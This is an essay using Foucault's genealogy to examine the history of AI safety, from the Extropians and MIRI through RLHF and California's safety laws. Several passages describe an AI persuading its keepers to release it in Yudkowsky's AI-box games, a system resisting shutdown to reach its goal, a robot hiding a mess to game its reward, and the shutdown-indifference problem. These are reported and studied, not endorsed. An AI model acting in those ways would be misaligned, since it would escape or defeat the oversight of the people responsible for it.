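Fraser considers several answers on Foucault's behalf. He may use "domination" as a general might, only to say who has the upper hand. But generals can usually name the two sides, which Foucault declined to do, and knowing who is losing gives nobody a reason to join them. Perhaps he had new values to replace the liberal ones about rights and limits, but Fraser could find no trace of them. Or perhaps he relied on familiar values. Readers of *Discipline and Punish* recoil from it, she suggests, because it describes people treated as things to be adjusted, with no respect for their dignity or autonomy. But Foucault had described the language of rights as a way of hiding domination, so he could not rely on it without contradicting himself. Fraser also complains that he calls too many things power. Every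 social practice constrains people somehow, but the rules of a language and a forced confession deserve different reactions.

Freyenhagen replies that Foucault did not hide his values. In an interview of January 1984, Foucault said that no society could do without relations of power, and that the task was to find laws, techniques and habits that would let people play these games of power "with a minimum of domination". Freyenhagen thinks critics overlooked this because they were looking for a positive ideal with a philosophical foundation, while Foucault offered only an evil to be minimized. Domination is a matter of degree, and depends on how far people can resist and whether the roles can be reversed. Foucault's example is marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A wife could deceive her husband or get money out of him, but these tricks never reversed the situation.

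Freyenhagen also distinguishes states of domination from what Foucault called effects of domination. A man in chains is in a state of domination whatever he believes. But many relations of power are fixed partly because people accept them as fixed, and Freyenhagen thinks a genealogist can help with these.

This is a good answer to what Foucault valued, though he gave it three years after Fraser had asked. It fits the 1971 essay badly, since nobody can keep domination to a minimum if, as he wrote there, humanity only proceeds from one domination to the next. It also doesn't explain why domination is bad. Freyenhagen suspects that the demand for a foundation assumes too much about what philosophy has to do, and he has a point, because people can reasonably oppose torture without a theory of ethics. But calling something domination doesn't settle hard cases. Freyenhagen himself allows that stopping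 a rapist may mean restraining him, which is also domination, and calls it the lesser evil. He needs some view of what people are owed to judge which evil is less.

Foucault could also have accepted Fraser's last suggestion. If people can seize rules from those who made them, as he thought, the language of rights can have served the powerful and still be the right language for a prisoner to use. (How far the origins of an idea should count against it is a separate question, which Amia Srinivasan and others have taken up.)

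### To subvert, to vindicate or to open up

Nietzsche used genealogy to discredit a morality, but the British philosopher Bernard Williams used it in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) to defend the value of truth. He wanted to show that people can go on valuing truth for its own sake after they learn how they came to value it. He begins with an imaginary society whose members cannot be everywhere at once, so they depend on one another for information. This works only if people take care to get things right and say what they believe. But if they valued truthfulness only when it was useful, they would drop it whenever a lie was more useful, and nobody could rely on anybody. So they have to value it for itself. Williams then adds real history about how people came to tell the truth about the past or about themselves.

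In *Two uses of genealogy*, Koopman admires the historical chapters but thinks they do not vindicate truthfulness, because they can show at most that people have valued truth at various times. The argument that every society needs truthfulness comes from the imaginary part, which he regards as an ordinary thought experiment. Others doubt that such stories should be called genealogies. In *History and the Will to Power*, Garruzzo (2025) complains that philosophers now use the word for any evaluation that appeals to origins, even when the story is hypothetical or openly teleological. In *Explanation and evaluation in Foucault’s genealogy of morality*, Lichtenstein (2023) likewise contrasts Foucault, who drew on historians' methods, with the many philosophers who avoid them.

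Williams's argument bears on whether Foucault's histories can claim to be true. A genealogist who works from documents depends on clerks having copied them correctly and on other historians reporting their findings honestly. He therefore needs the two habits Williams defends, accuracy and sincerity. He can write a critical history of how people acquired these habits, but he has to rely on them to write it.

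Koopman thinks Foucault wanted to show how things people had taken for granted became problems they had to work on, rather than to subvert or vindicate those things. In his last years Foucault called his work a history of "problematizations". Koopman says that Nietzsche tried to do away with the ideas he examined, whereas Foucault pointed out problems that people had not noticed. On this view, Fraser was criticizing Foucault for failing to reach verdicts he had never tried to reach. In *Revising Foucault*, Koopman (2010) also disputes Habermas's view that Foucault simply set power against freedom. If Koopman is right, Foucault's message was never only that people should resist power.

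But Foucault said his point was that "everything is dangerous", not that everything is bad, and danger is not a neutral idea either, because something is dangerous to somebody only if it threatens a thing that matters. A genealogist who points out dangers has already made the kind of judgement Fraser wanted to hear about, even if he has not reached a verdict.

For Saar, a genealogy is meant to change how its readers see themselves. Readers ask to be told how they came to be as they are, in a way that makes them stop wanting to be what they thought they had to be and shows them that they have a choice. He thinks this is why genealogists write about their own culture and why they exaggerate. Such a story could free someone who had thought there was no alternative, but it doesn't guarantee that the alternative is better. Exaggeration is also an odd choice for someone who wants readers to trust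 their account of the documents.

Lorenzini (2020), in *On possibilising genealogy*, thinks most of Foucault's defenders concede too much when they say that genealogy opens up a space of freedom but gives nobody a reason to use it. He points out that Foucault's histories are full of people who did use it. Foucault lectured on the Nu-pieds, the "barefoot" rebels of Normandy in 1639, and on hysterical patients who resisted their doctors. If these people could refuse to be governed in a certain way, so can their successors. Lorenzini calls genealogy that shows this "possibilising". He thinks it also commits readers to carry on the struggle in some form, because they come to see themselves as part of a "we" that includes the rebels of the past.

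A reviewer asked Lorenzini whether neo-Nazis could write such a history about the defeated Nazis. He answers that they could not, because their "we" is fixed in advance and excludes people, whereas the "we" that genealogy creates stays open. This answer rules out the neo-Nazis, but it relies on the value of openness, which Lorenzini brought to the history rather than found in it.

The opponents of smallpox vaccination in Victorian England are a harder case for Lorenzini. An 1853 act required parents to vaccinate their infants, and the authorities fined those who refused and sometimes jailed them. Many were poor, and they objected to the state's power over their children's bodies. Anyone could join them, and in 1898 they won an exemption for conscientious objectors. They seem to meet all of Lorenzini's conditions. But whether anyone should carry on their struggle depends on two questions that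 a history of the resistance doesn't answer: whether vaccination worked, which it did, and when a state may compel people for the sake of others' health.

The dispute continues. *Foucault's genealogical normative stance* (2025), published in the critical theory journal *Thesis Eleven*, returns to Habermas's critique and examines whether genealogy can ground a normative position. In *On critical genealogy*, Harcourt (2024) proposes judging genealogies by whether they help to transform ourselves, other people and society in a valuable way. This supplies the test that Foucault left out, but it still needs a standard for what counts as valuable. It also makes truth seem optional, because a false history can have excellent results.

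In the early seventeenth century the lawyer Sir Edward Coke taught that Magna Carta had confirmed the ancient liberties of all English people, including trial by jury. Much of this was wrong, but it helped Parliament to restrain Charles I. In the 1680s Robert Brady, a royal physician who knew the medieval records well, challenged Coke's version, arguing that the old liberties were only grants from feudal kings. This suited Charles II, who was then ruling without Parliament. Brady was right about much of the Middle Ages. This did not mean that Charles was entitled to rule alone, but it weakened any argument that depended on Coke's history. John Locke wrote his defence of limited government at about the same time and did not base it on Magna Carta.

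## How did ideas about AI safety come about?

The history of ideas about AI safety is short and unusually well documented, because the people involved argued on mailing lists and websites and mostly kept the archives. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a warning from Norbert Wiener that dates from 1960, but much of the present field descends from a few groups that formed after 1990. The archives overrepresent people who liked to write long posts. Engineers who checked aircraft software in the 1990s left test reports, but hardly anyone reads them as part of this history.

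### The Extropians

The Extropians mailing list began in 1991 as an offshoot of *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More, a philosopher, and Tom Morrow, a lawyer, had started in California. Its members looked forward to technology freeing people from ageing and scarcity, and many hoped it would free them from government too. They discussed freezing the dead, copying minds into computers and creating digital money that no state controlled. Members in the 1990s included the economist Robin Hanson, a philosophy student called Nick Bostrom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught teenager from Chicago. Another member, Hal Finney, received the first bitcoin payment in 2009. Cryptocurrency fortunes later paid for a good deal of work on AI safety, so the field is connected to the list by money as well as ideas.

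Most Extropians expected machines smarter than people to be good news, and Yudkowsky was impatient for them. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he reconstructs his 1997 argument for building a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility doesn't affect what we should do. We can therefore act as if life has a meaning. People have failed to work out what it is, so we need a superintelligence to find it. If the superintelligence wipes us out, then either doing so was right or nothing is right, in which case there was no reason not to build it.

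Yudkowsky later identified flaws in this argument. Its first step would also rule out the case where everything is equally meaningful. More seriously, he had assumed that any mind that worked out what was right would feel bound to do it. Much of the later worry about AI depends on rejecting this assumption, since a machine could understand what people value and not care about it. One of the field's main ideas is therefore a correction of one of its founders' mistakes.

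### The Singularity Institute

In July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, its official purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigns for governments to stop anyone from building such an AI.

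In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) was already asking whether a mind at or above the human level would help or harm the world, and how to design one that would help, though he still meant to build one. This doesn't fit the story people sometimes tell, in which the founders gave no thought to danger at first and only later recognized it.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Eliezer Yudkowsky dates his change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and concluded that, if they had worked at all, they would have killed him. He writes that he had known about the risk without feeling that it was real, like a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt. He decided he had to say he was not ready to write code. He lost status among people who hoped to build advanced AI, because they respected programmers and had no recognized role for someone still working out what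 to program.

By this account, Yudkowsky changed his own mind without being defeated by an opponent. But he is the only witness, and he published his account in 2008. He also says in the other essay that he does not trust his reconstruction of his earlier thinking and finds his old writings too painful to reread. One reader answered the 2008 post by quoting a message from 9 December 2002, in which Yudkowsky said he would gladly offer ideas for enhancing human intelligence if someone put up at least a hundred million dollars a year, but that nobody was paying enough attention and computers kept getting faster. The reader could not tell whether Yudkowsky wrote this before or after the great realization. The message suggests that he still saw AI as the practical option around the time he says everything fell into place.

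The institute renamed itself MIRI in 2013 and let Singularity University have the "Singularity" brand, which put some distance between the institute and the transhumanists. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs, and in January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. When the founders lost their original project, they took up a subject that almost nobody else was working on.

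Yudkowsky recruited people largely by arguing with them. In 2002 two members of a mailing list he ran said they would simply keep a dangerous AI locked up. He played the AI in a text conversation with each of them, and both agreed to let him out. He never released the transcripts, so outsiders cannot tell what persuaded the two members.

Yudkowsky reached far more people with his blog posts. Hanson started a blog called *Overcoming Bias* in 2006, and Yudkowsky's posts there became the core of LessWrong, a forum he launched in 2009. Most of the posts were about how to reason well, which he thought people had to learn before they could see the problem with AI. He also wrote a very long Harry Potter fan fiction for the same purpose. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many of today's most prominent researchers credit his writings, including the fan fiction, with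 bringing them into the field. The fan fiction's role fits Foucault's view that historical beginnings are lowly.

### Oxford

Bostrom brought similar worries into academia. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the field its central term, "existential risk", which he defined as a risk of wiping out intelligent life from Earth or drastically and permanently curtailing its potential. He ranked the sudden disasters roughly by how likely he thought they were, placing badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in.

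The paper also shows its transhumanist origins. It appeared in a journal that transhumanists had founded, and the "potential" in its definition of existential risk included becoming posthuman. One of Bostrom's four categories covered futures in which humanity survives but never becomes posthuman. Most people who now use the phrase mean extinction or something about as bad, and many would be surprised that staying human might once have qualified. A parent who fears that AI will kill everyone can use the term without wanting to become posthuman, so the old meaning does not determine the new one. But readers need to know the old meaning to understand what counted as a loss in the early papers.

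In 2003 Bostrom published the field's best-known thought experiment, about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. It's hard to say whose idea this was, because in March of that year Yudkowsky had written to the Extropians list and mentioned a machine devoted to making endless paperclips. He later complained that people had misunderstood the example, which he had meant to be about an AI that ends up wanting something nobody asked for. Most people know only the version in which a factory owner gives an AI a careless order.

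Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Its central argument is that a very capable system with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, since both would help it reach the goal. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, had made much the same argument in 2008 to a far smaller audience. Bostrom had an Oxford post and a university press, and his book came out just after neural networks had begun to improve quickly. Elon Musk recommended it to his followers in August 2014, and Sam Altman did so on his blog in February 2015.

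Oxford closed the institute in April 2024, after its faculty had for several years stopped it from hiring or raising money. By then governments were holding summits on AI safety.

### How a sceptic became a funder

Effective altruism could have developed without any connection to AI. The two became connected partly through personal ties. Toby Ord, who in 2009 started a pledge to give to effective charities, was a researcher at Bostrom's institute, which for years shared an office in Oxford with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

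The clearest case of persuasion is Holden Karnofsky, who had left a hedge fund to help found GiveWell, a group that looks for the charities with the best evidence behind them. In May 2012 he posted a long criticism of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong, the forum where its supporters gathered, and said he would not recommend giving the institute money. He argued that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent pursuing goals, when people might instead build a tool like Google Maps, which works out a route but doesn't drive the car. LessWrong's readers heavily upvoted the post, and the institute's director accepted much of its criticism of how the institute was run.

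In 2016 Karnofsky described how he had changed his mind. He had assumed that AI experts had good reasons for being unconcerned but hadn't bothered to write them down, and had thought that one such reason might be the difference between tools and agents. As he got to know the experts and saw how they responded to Bostrom's book, he concluded that they had no such reasons and that no established field had studied the question. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It made AI risk a priority that year and became the field's largest funder.

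This looks much more like an argument than a struggle. Karnofsky stated his objection in public, said what would count against it, and gave it up after checking. But he had also become close to people in the field. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that he was engaged to the sister of an OpenAI researcher and shared a house with that researcher and another. A historian can still read his arguments, but cannot easily separate them from these relationships.

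### Money

The first significant donors were Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *Timeline of AI safety* dates Thiel's last donation to 2015. In January of that year, a few months after recommending Bostrom's book, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit in Massachusetts. About 300 teams applied for a share, and in July the institute awarded roughly $7 million to 37 of them. Some of that money came from Open Philanthropy. For many academics, this was the first chance to be paid to work on AI safety.

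| Date | Funder | Sum | Recipient or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk | $10 million | Future of Life Institute |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $30 million | OpenAI |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3.75 million | MIRI |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55 million over five years | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Washington |
| 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | $15–20 million | Various groups, many of them in AI safety |
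| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | About $160 million committed by September | AI, pandemics and other long-term causes |
| From January 2024 to late 2025 | Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Over $205 million | "Navigating transformative AI" |

These sums depended a lot on luck. *Timeline of AI safety* attributes several donations to MIRI in 2017 to people who had got rich when cryptocurrency prices soared. Tallinn's giving jumped in 2021 mainly because the price of ether, a cryptocurrency, rose steeply after he made a pledge in 2020.

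The largest accident was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken up effective altruism as a student. In February 2022 he launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. The fund's staff resigned the day before FTX went bankrupt that November. FTX's customers could not get their money back, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Some people had left jobs or started projects because they expected grants that never arrived, and others worried that the bankruptcy lawyers would reclaim grant money they had already spent.

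Bankman-Fried had also put about $500 million of customers' money into Anthropic, an AI company founded the year before by people worried about safety. He invested partly out of concern about AI. The shares rose in value as AI boomed, and in 2024 the bankruptcy estate sold them for around $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying the customers.

The field is still small. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full time, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on subjects such as policy. In 2022 he had counted about 400. The total depends heavily on which organizations are included, and it would be much larger if it covered everyone who tests software. Demand to join the field has grown faster than the field. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for new researchers, rose about twentyfold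 in three years.

The $205 million figure also comes from Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. According to the same article, training one leading AI model in 2025 took computing worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The field's largest funder therefore spent about as much on AI in two years as a company might spend on training a single model.

### The companies that the warnings helped to start

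People who warned about advanced AI also persuaded others to build it. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the "doomer" writings that alarm today's protesters also inspired Altman to found OpenAI. Altman himself wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and helping DeepMind, now part of Google, find funding. DeepMind's founders had met Thiel through a Singularity Institute conference, and he became one of their first investors.

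Émile Torres, a philosopher interviewed in Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, once worked on AI safety and is now a harsh critic of it. Torres says that the profit motive may be less than half the explanation for the leading AI companies, because their founders already believed that creating a superintelligence would be the most important event in history. If you tell ambitious people that a machine will decide the fate of the world, some of them will want to build it. They can also reason that it would be safer in their hands.

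OpenAI's founders, including Musk and Altman, reasoned this way in 2015 when they set up a rival to Google. In 2021 a group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, largely because of disagreements about safety, and it became a rival to OpenAI. In March 2023 Musk incorporated his own AI company, and two weeks later he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. No one had planned the resulting race, and most who joined it had said they wanted to avoid one.

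### A cleaning robot

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment, and the researchers who worried about existential risk from AI, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared the academics' suspicion to how you feel about someone who wants to recruit you to their religion.

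*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others, gave machine-learning researchers a more ordinary way into the subject. The six researchers, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, used an office cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid side effects. It might hide a mess if its reward depended on not seeing any (reward hacking). Its owner would not have time to check everything it did, so it would have to learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight). It should try new ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). And habits learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

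*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces these five problems directly to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The acknowledgements in *Concrete Problems* support this, since they thank Ord and Karnofsky and say that one author, Paul Christiano, had one of the Musk-funded grants. But *Concrete Problems* also says that people can discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Reinforcement-learning researchers already knew about systems that found silly ways to score points. Many could now work on such problems without holding any view about the end of the world.

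In Foucault's terms this was an emergence, because new people took up an existing subject and put it to a new use. Machine-learning researchers gained a list of problems they could work on. People worried about extinction gained recruits, though they could no longer define the subject on their own. Researchers who studied bias and privacy gained less. *Concrete Problems* mentions privacy and fairness but sets them aside as separate matters, and people who used the term "AI safety" afterward largely continued to exclude them.

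Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe the result as a mismatch between two concepts. Most researchers define the field roughly as "preventing harm from AI systems", which would include work on a hiring program that rejects women. In practice, they often treat such work as marginal and reserve the name for catastrophes that future systems might cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think researchers should apply their own definition. They argue that people should compare harms on their merits instead of excluding some in advance, though they don't claim that bias is as bad as extinction. *Mind the Gap!* examines more than 6,000 papers and finds the same division in who works with whom. Safety and ethics researchers mostly work within their own group, with few links between the two.

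### Ahmed and colleagues on the community

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, noticed that a tightly knit group she had been running into for years at Berkeley suddenly had a lot of money. She and four colleagues published *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), the most detailed academic study of how the group works. They studied how its members come to share beliefs and pass them on, not whether those beliefs are true.

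Ahmed and her colleagues started with the projects that the FTX Future Fund had paid for, as she explains in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, and then looked at what the people involved read and wrote. They studied four kinds of activity. The first is building a community online through forums and career advice. The paper opens with an imagined student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, goes to work for an AI company, and spends her evenings reading forum posts about how to make its models safer. The second is forecasting, especially when AI will match human abilities. The third is research, much of which appears on forums without peer review, so people build on one another's results within days. The fourth is prize competitions, which draw in outsiders.

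Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that effective altruists, people who study existential risk and several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed told Overthink that the community was not very big in 2022 but had a lot of money, and that its members had a small canon of books, including Bostrom's and Ord's. They had spread through companies, universities and policy organizations, which gave them influence out of proportion to their numbers. Her later work looks at the community's influence on the press. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* she worries about philanthropists who pay for journalists to work in major newsrooms, because some of those journalists may already hold the community's views.

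Other people have described the same habits. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places, and Transformer repeats them: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write papers for those places, and they are too busy. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for independent tests of their main claim, such as a replication or an outside audit, and found none, though nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly. This was a pilot for a larger study, and Navaie coded all the papers himself, so the results are only rough.

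The study by Ahmed and her colleagues has some weaknesses as evidence. They chose not to examine other communities in depth, so a reader cannot tell how unusual this one is. String theorists, for example, also have a canon, hire one another's students and put papers online before peer review. Ahmed and her colleagues also started with people who had taken money from a single fund, which made them more likely to find a single community.

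Some of Ahmed's other remarks suggest looser ties. She told Hendrix that some computer science professors had used FTX money to get out of a semester's teaching and thought of it as just another grant. She has also met people wearing effective-altruism clothing who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. People who share a canon can also draw opposite conclusions from it. Anthropic's founders and Yudkowsky have read most of the same books, but he thinks their company should stop what it is doing.

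Prizes for arguments about AI risk show how hard it is to tell persuasion from recruitment. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that would substantially change its staff's estimates of the danger from AI, in either direction. Few funders have offered so much for arguments against their own views. But the staff would have judged the entries, and entrants had to learn to frame the question as the community did. The fund collapsed before it could award anything. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023.

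### Alignment becomes a way to train products

In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote about "friendly" AI. Around 2014 he and his colleagues at MIRI began to write about "aligning" a superintelligence with human interests, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote about "value alignment". The new term was less cosy and sounded more like engineering, but it still referred to an unsolved problem about machines that did not yet exist.

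In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for teaching a system a goal that is hard to write down. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns from many such choices to predict what the person would prefer, and the system trains to earn high scores from that program. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 choices, which took less than an hour. They saw the method as a small step towards controlling much more capable systems.

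OpenAI then applied the method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, to language models. GPT-3, its 2020 model, continued whatever text it received, so a request for a poem might get a list of similar requests. OpenAI hired about 40 people to write good answers and rank the model's attempts, and used this work to train new versions. The same people preferred one trained model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. In January 2022 OpenAI made the trained models the default for paying customers, and announced this under the title *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. It released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, that November.

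For many engineers, "alignment" came to mean a stage of production in which a company trains a raw model to be helpful and polite, and to refuse requests such as how to make a bomb. Some users came to use the word as a complaint. In 2023 hobbyists began removing refusals from training data and releasing the resulting models as "uncensored", because they thought companies had spoiled the original models by aligning them. Yudkowsky thought the word no longer named the problem he cared about, and began calling that problem "AI notkilleveryoneism".

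The companies gained the most, because the method turned a curiosity into a product people would pay for. Alignment researchers gained jobs, budgets and real systems to experiment on, while Yudkowsky's side lost control of a term. The people who rank and label the outputs earned wages, though often low ones. Ahmed told Hendrix, citing the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, that data workers who look at disturbing material are paid very little, and that some of them believe in the grand story about AI without seeing that its benefits may never reach them.

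The idealists themselves did much to bring this idea into companies. Christiano led the team at OpenAI that first applied the method to language models. He has since defended the work, arguing that researchers needed to try simple methods before they could study how those methods fail, though he accepts that it probably sped up commercial AI somewhat. The method teaches a machine to do what people approve of, which is useful both to someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe and to someone who wants to sell a chatbot, though it could not have served just any purpose.

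The older meaning is still used alongside the new one, and both appear in Navaie's article. He defines alignment as the problem of keeping very capable systems acceptably compatible with human values even in the worst case, but his sample of alignment research includes papers on learning from human feedback.

### From "safety" to "security"

The British government changed the name of one small organization three times in under two years. In April 2023 it announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute, and other countries followed.

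On 11 February 2025 JD Vance, the American vice-president, told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Three days later Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical weapons and crime, and would not look at bias or freedom of speech. In June Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, though he kept it as one of the centre's main concerns.

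Much of the work went on as before. The British institute still tested new models for dangerous abilities, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. Transformer lists Christiano as head of safety at the renamed American centre. Testing whether a model can help make a nerve agent involves the same work whether a minister calls it safety or security. The procedure outlived the official reason for it, as Nietzsche said of punishment.

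The new word did make a difference to people outside. Intelligence agencies and police forces gained a larger role. Researchers on bias, who had already lost out when "safety" came to mean catastrophe, lost again when a government explicitly excluded their subject. People worried about extinction kept most of their projects but had to describe them in terms a defence ministry would like. An election had changed who was in power in Washington, and British ministers wanted to get on with the new administration. Nobody seems to have won an argument about whether "safety" was the wrong word. Of the changes in this history, this one comes closest to what Foucault described.

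### Promises become law

The companies' safety frameworks began as promises. In September 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", an idea it had developed with a small non-profit founded by Christiano. The company promised to test its models for certain dangerous abilities, and to have specified protections in place before training or releasing any model with those abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar documents within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to do the same.

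People supported these documents for different reasons. Some of the non-profit's staff hoped companies would commit in advance to stopping if they could not make a model safe. A company could point to its framework as evidence that it did not need regulating. Legislators saw a ready-made rule that the industry had already called reasonable.

California first tried to use it in 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan, have outside auditors check that they followed it, and be able to shut a model down. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused, or was about to cause, great harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who argued that it would hurt universities and small developers. Anthropic wanted changes, got some of them, and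 said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, saying that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security.

He then asked Li and other experts to advise him on what to do instead. In their June 2025 report, they recommended that the state require companies to disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow the report, and Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after his veto. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish and follow a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers, and violations can cost a company up to $1 million each.

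New York's RAISE Act had a harder time becoming law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to bring it close to California's law and cut the maximum first fine to $1 million. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Alex Bores, one of the bill's two sponsors, ran for Congress, a political fund with money from AI investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made him its first target.

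Companies that break their own safety promises can now face a penalty, which safety campaigners had wanted for years. The large companies gained a law that resembles what most of them were already doing and lets them decide most of what their frameworks contain. A company can therefore reduce its risk of a penalty by promising little, although the public can at least read what it has promised. Those who had wanted the outside audits and the shutdown requirement in SB 1047 lost the most.

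There was plenty of lobbying and money in California too, and Newsom had reasons to keep the technology industry happy. But anyone can check the reasons given in the experts' report, which include evidence from earlier disputes over tobacco and fossil fuels about what happens when companies don't disclose the risks they know about. Li, who had helped defeat Wiener's first bill, co-wrote the report, and Wiener changed his new bill to fit it.

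## Do accounts of AI safety's roots look for a pure origin?

A reader can derive five questions from Foucault's essay to ask about histories of AI safety, most of which were written to defend or attack the field.

1. Does the author treat the subject as one thing because it has one name? Foucault thought that tracing descent "fragments what was thought unified".
2. Does the author make the past secretly direct the present, so that an idea's ancestors decide what it means now?
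3. Does the author read a present use back into the beginning, as "an obscure purpose that seeks its realization"?
4. Does the author record accidents, and moments when something could have happened and didn't?
5. Does the author say where they stand, as Foucault wanted historians to do?

The five questions mostly help to find where a neat story needs checking. A history that does badly on all of them may still have its facts right, and even a candid author who notices accidents can get dates wrong.

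### From speculation to science

The most flattering account is a story of progress. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes the study of existential risk from AI as "maturing from pure speculation into a rigorous, academic discipline" and divides its history into three eras. The first, before 2000, was speculative. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist, warned that this might end in human extinction. The second era came in the 2000s, when Yudkowsky and Bostrom brought in decision theory, the mathematics of choosing the action with the best expected result. The third began shortly after *Superintelligence*, when money and talent arrived, neural networks were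 improving, and researchers could run more experiments.

The chapter opens with *Frankenstein* and other old stories about creations that turn on their makers, and calls the alignment problem a refinement of that fear. But *Frankenstein* is about neglect. Victor runs away from his creature, and it becomes violent after people keep rejecting it. This only slightly resembles the story of a paperclip machine, which does harm by pursuing a badly worded goal.

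Burden similarly calls early passages from Turing and Good the "nascent stirrings" of the alignment problem, which turns both men into early contributors to a project that did not exist at the time. The Turing quotation, from a 1950 paper, is his admission that he had no very convincing arguments for his view that machines could think. He wrote about machines taking control the following year. Good begins his paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. He added that the machine had better be docile enough to tell us how to control it, and this half-sentence is why he is now seen as an ancestor of AI safety.

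Burden covers accidents better. The chapter records the Singularity Institute's change of aim, though Burden says it is unclear exactly when this happened. Burden also questions the second era's assumption that a superintelligence would always calculate how to get the most of whatever it valued, noting that humans don't obviously behave this way. But the largest accident in the story appears under the heading "Interlude". In 2012 neural networks, an idea decades old, suddenly began to beat other methods, partly because researchers could run them on chips that companies had developed for video games. Nobody in AI safety had planned this, and it changed what most of the field worked on.

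But some of the progress is real. Nate Soares and colleagues tried to work out how much an AI should value being switched off. The AI will resist if it values this too little, and will misbehave to get someone to press the button if it values it too much. If it is exactly indifferent, it has reason to take large gambles, because it loses nothing by shutting down whenever one goes wrong. Nobody could learn anything this definite from *Frankenstein*. A historian who ruled out progress in advance, as Foucault comes close to doing, could not describe this result.

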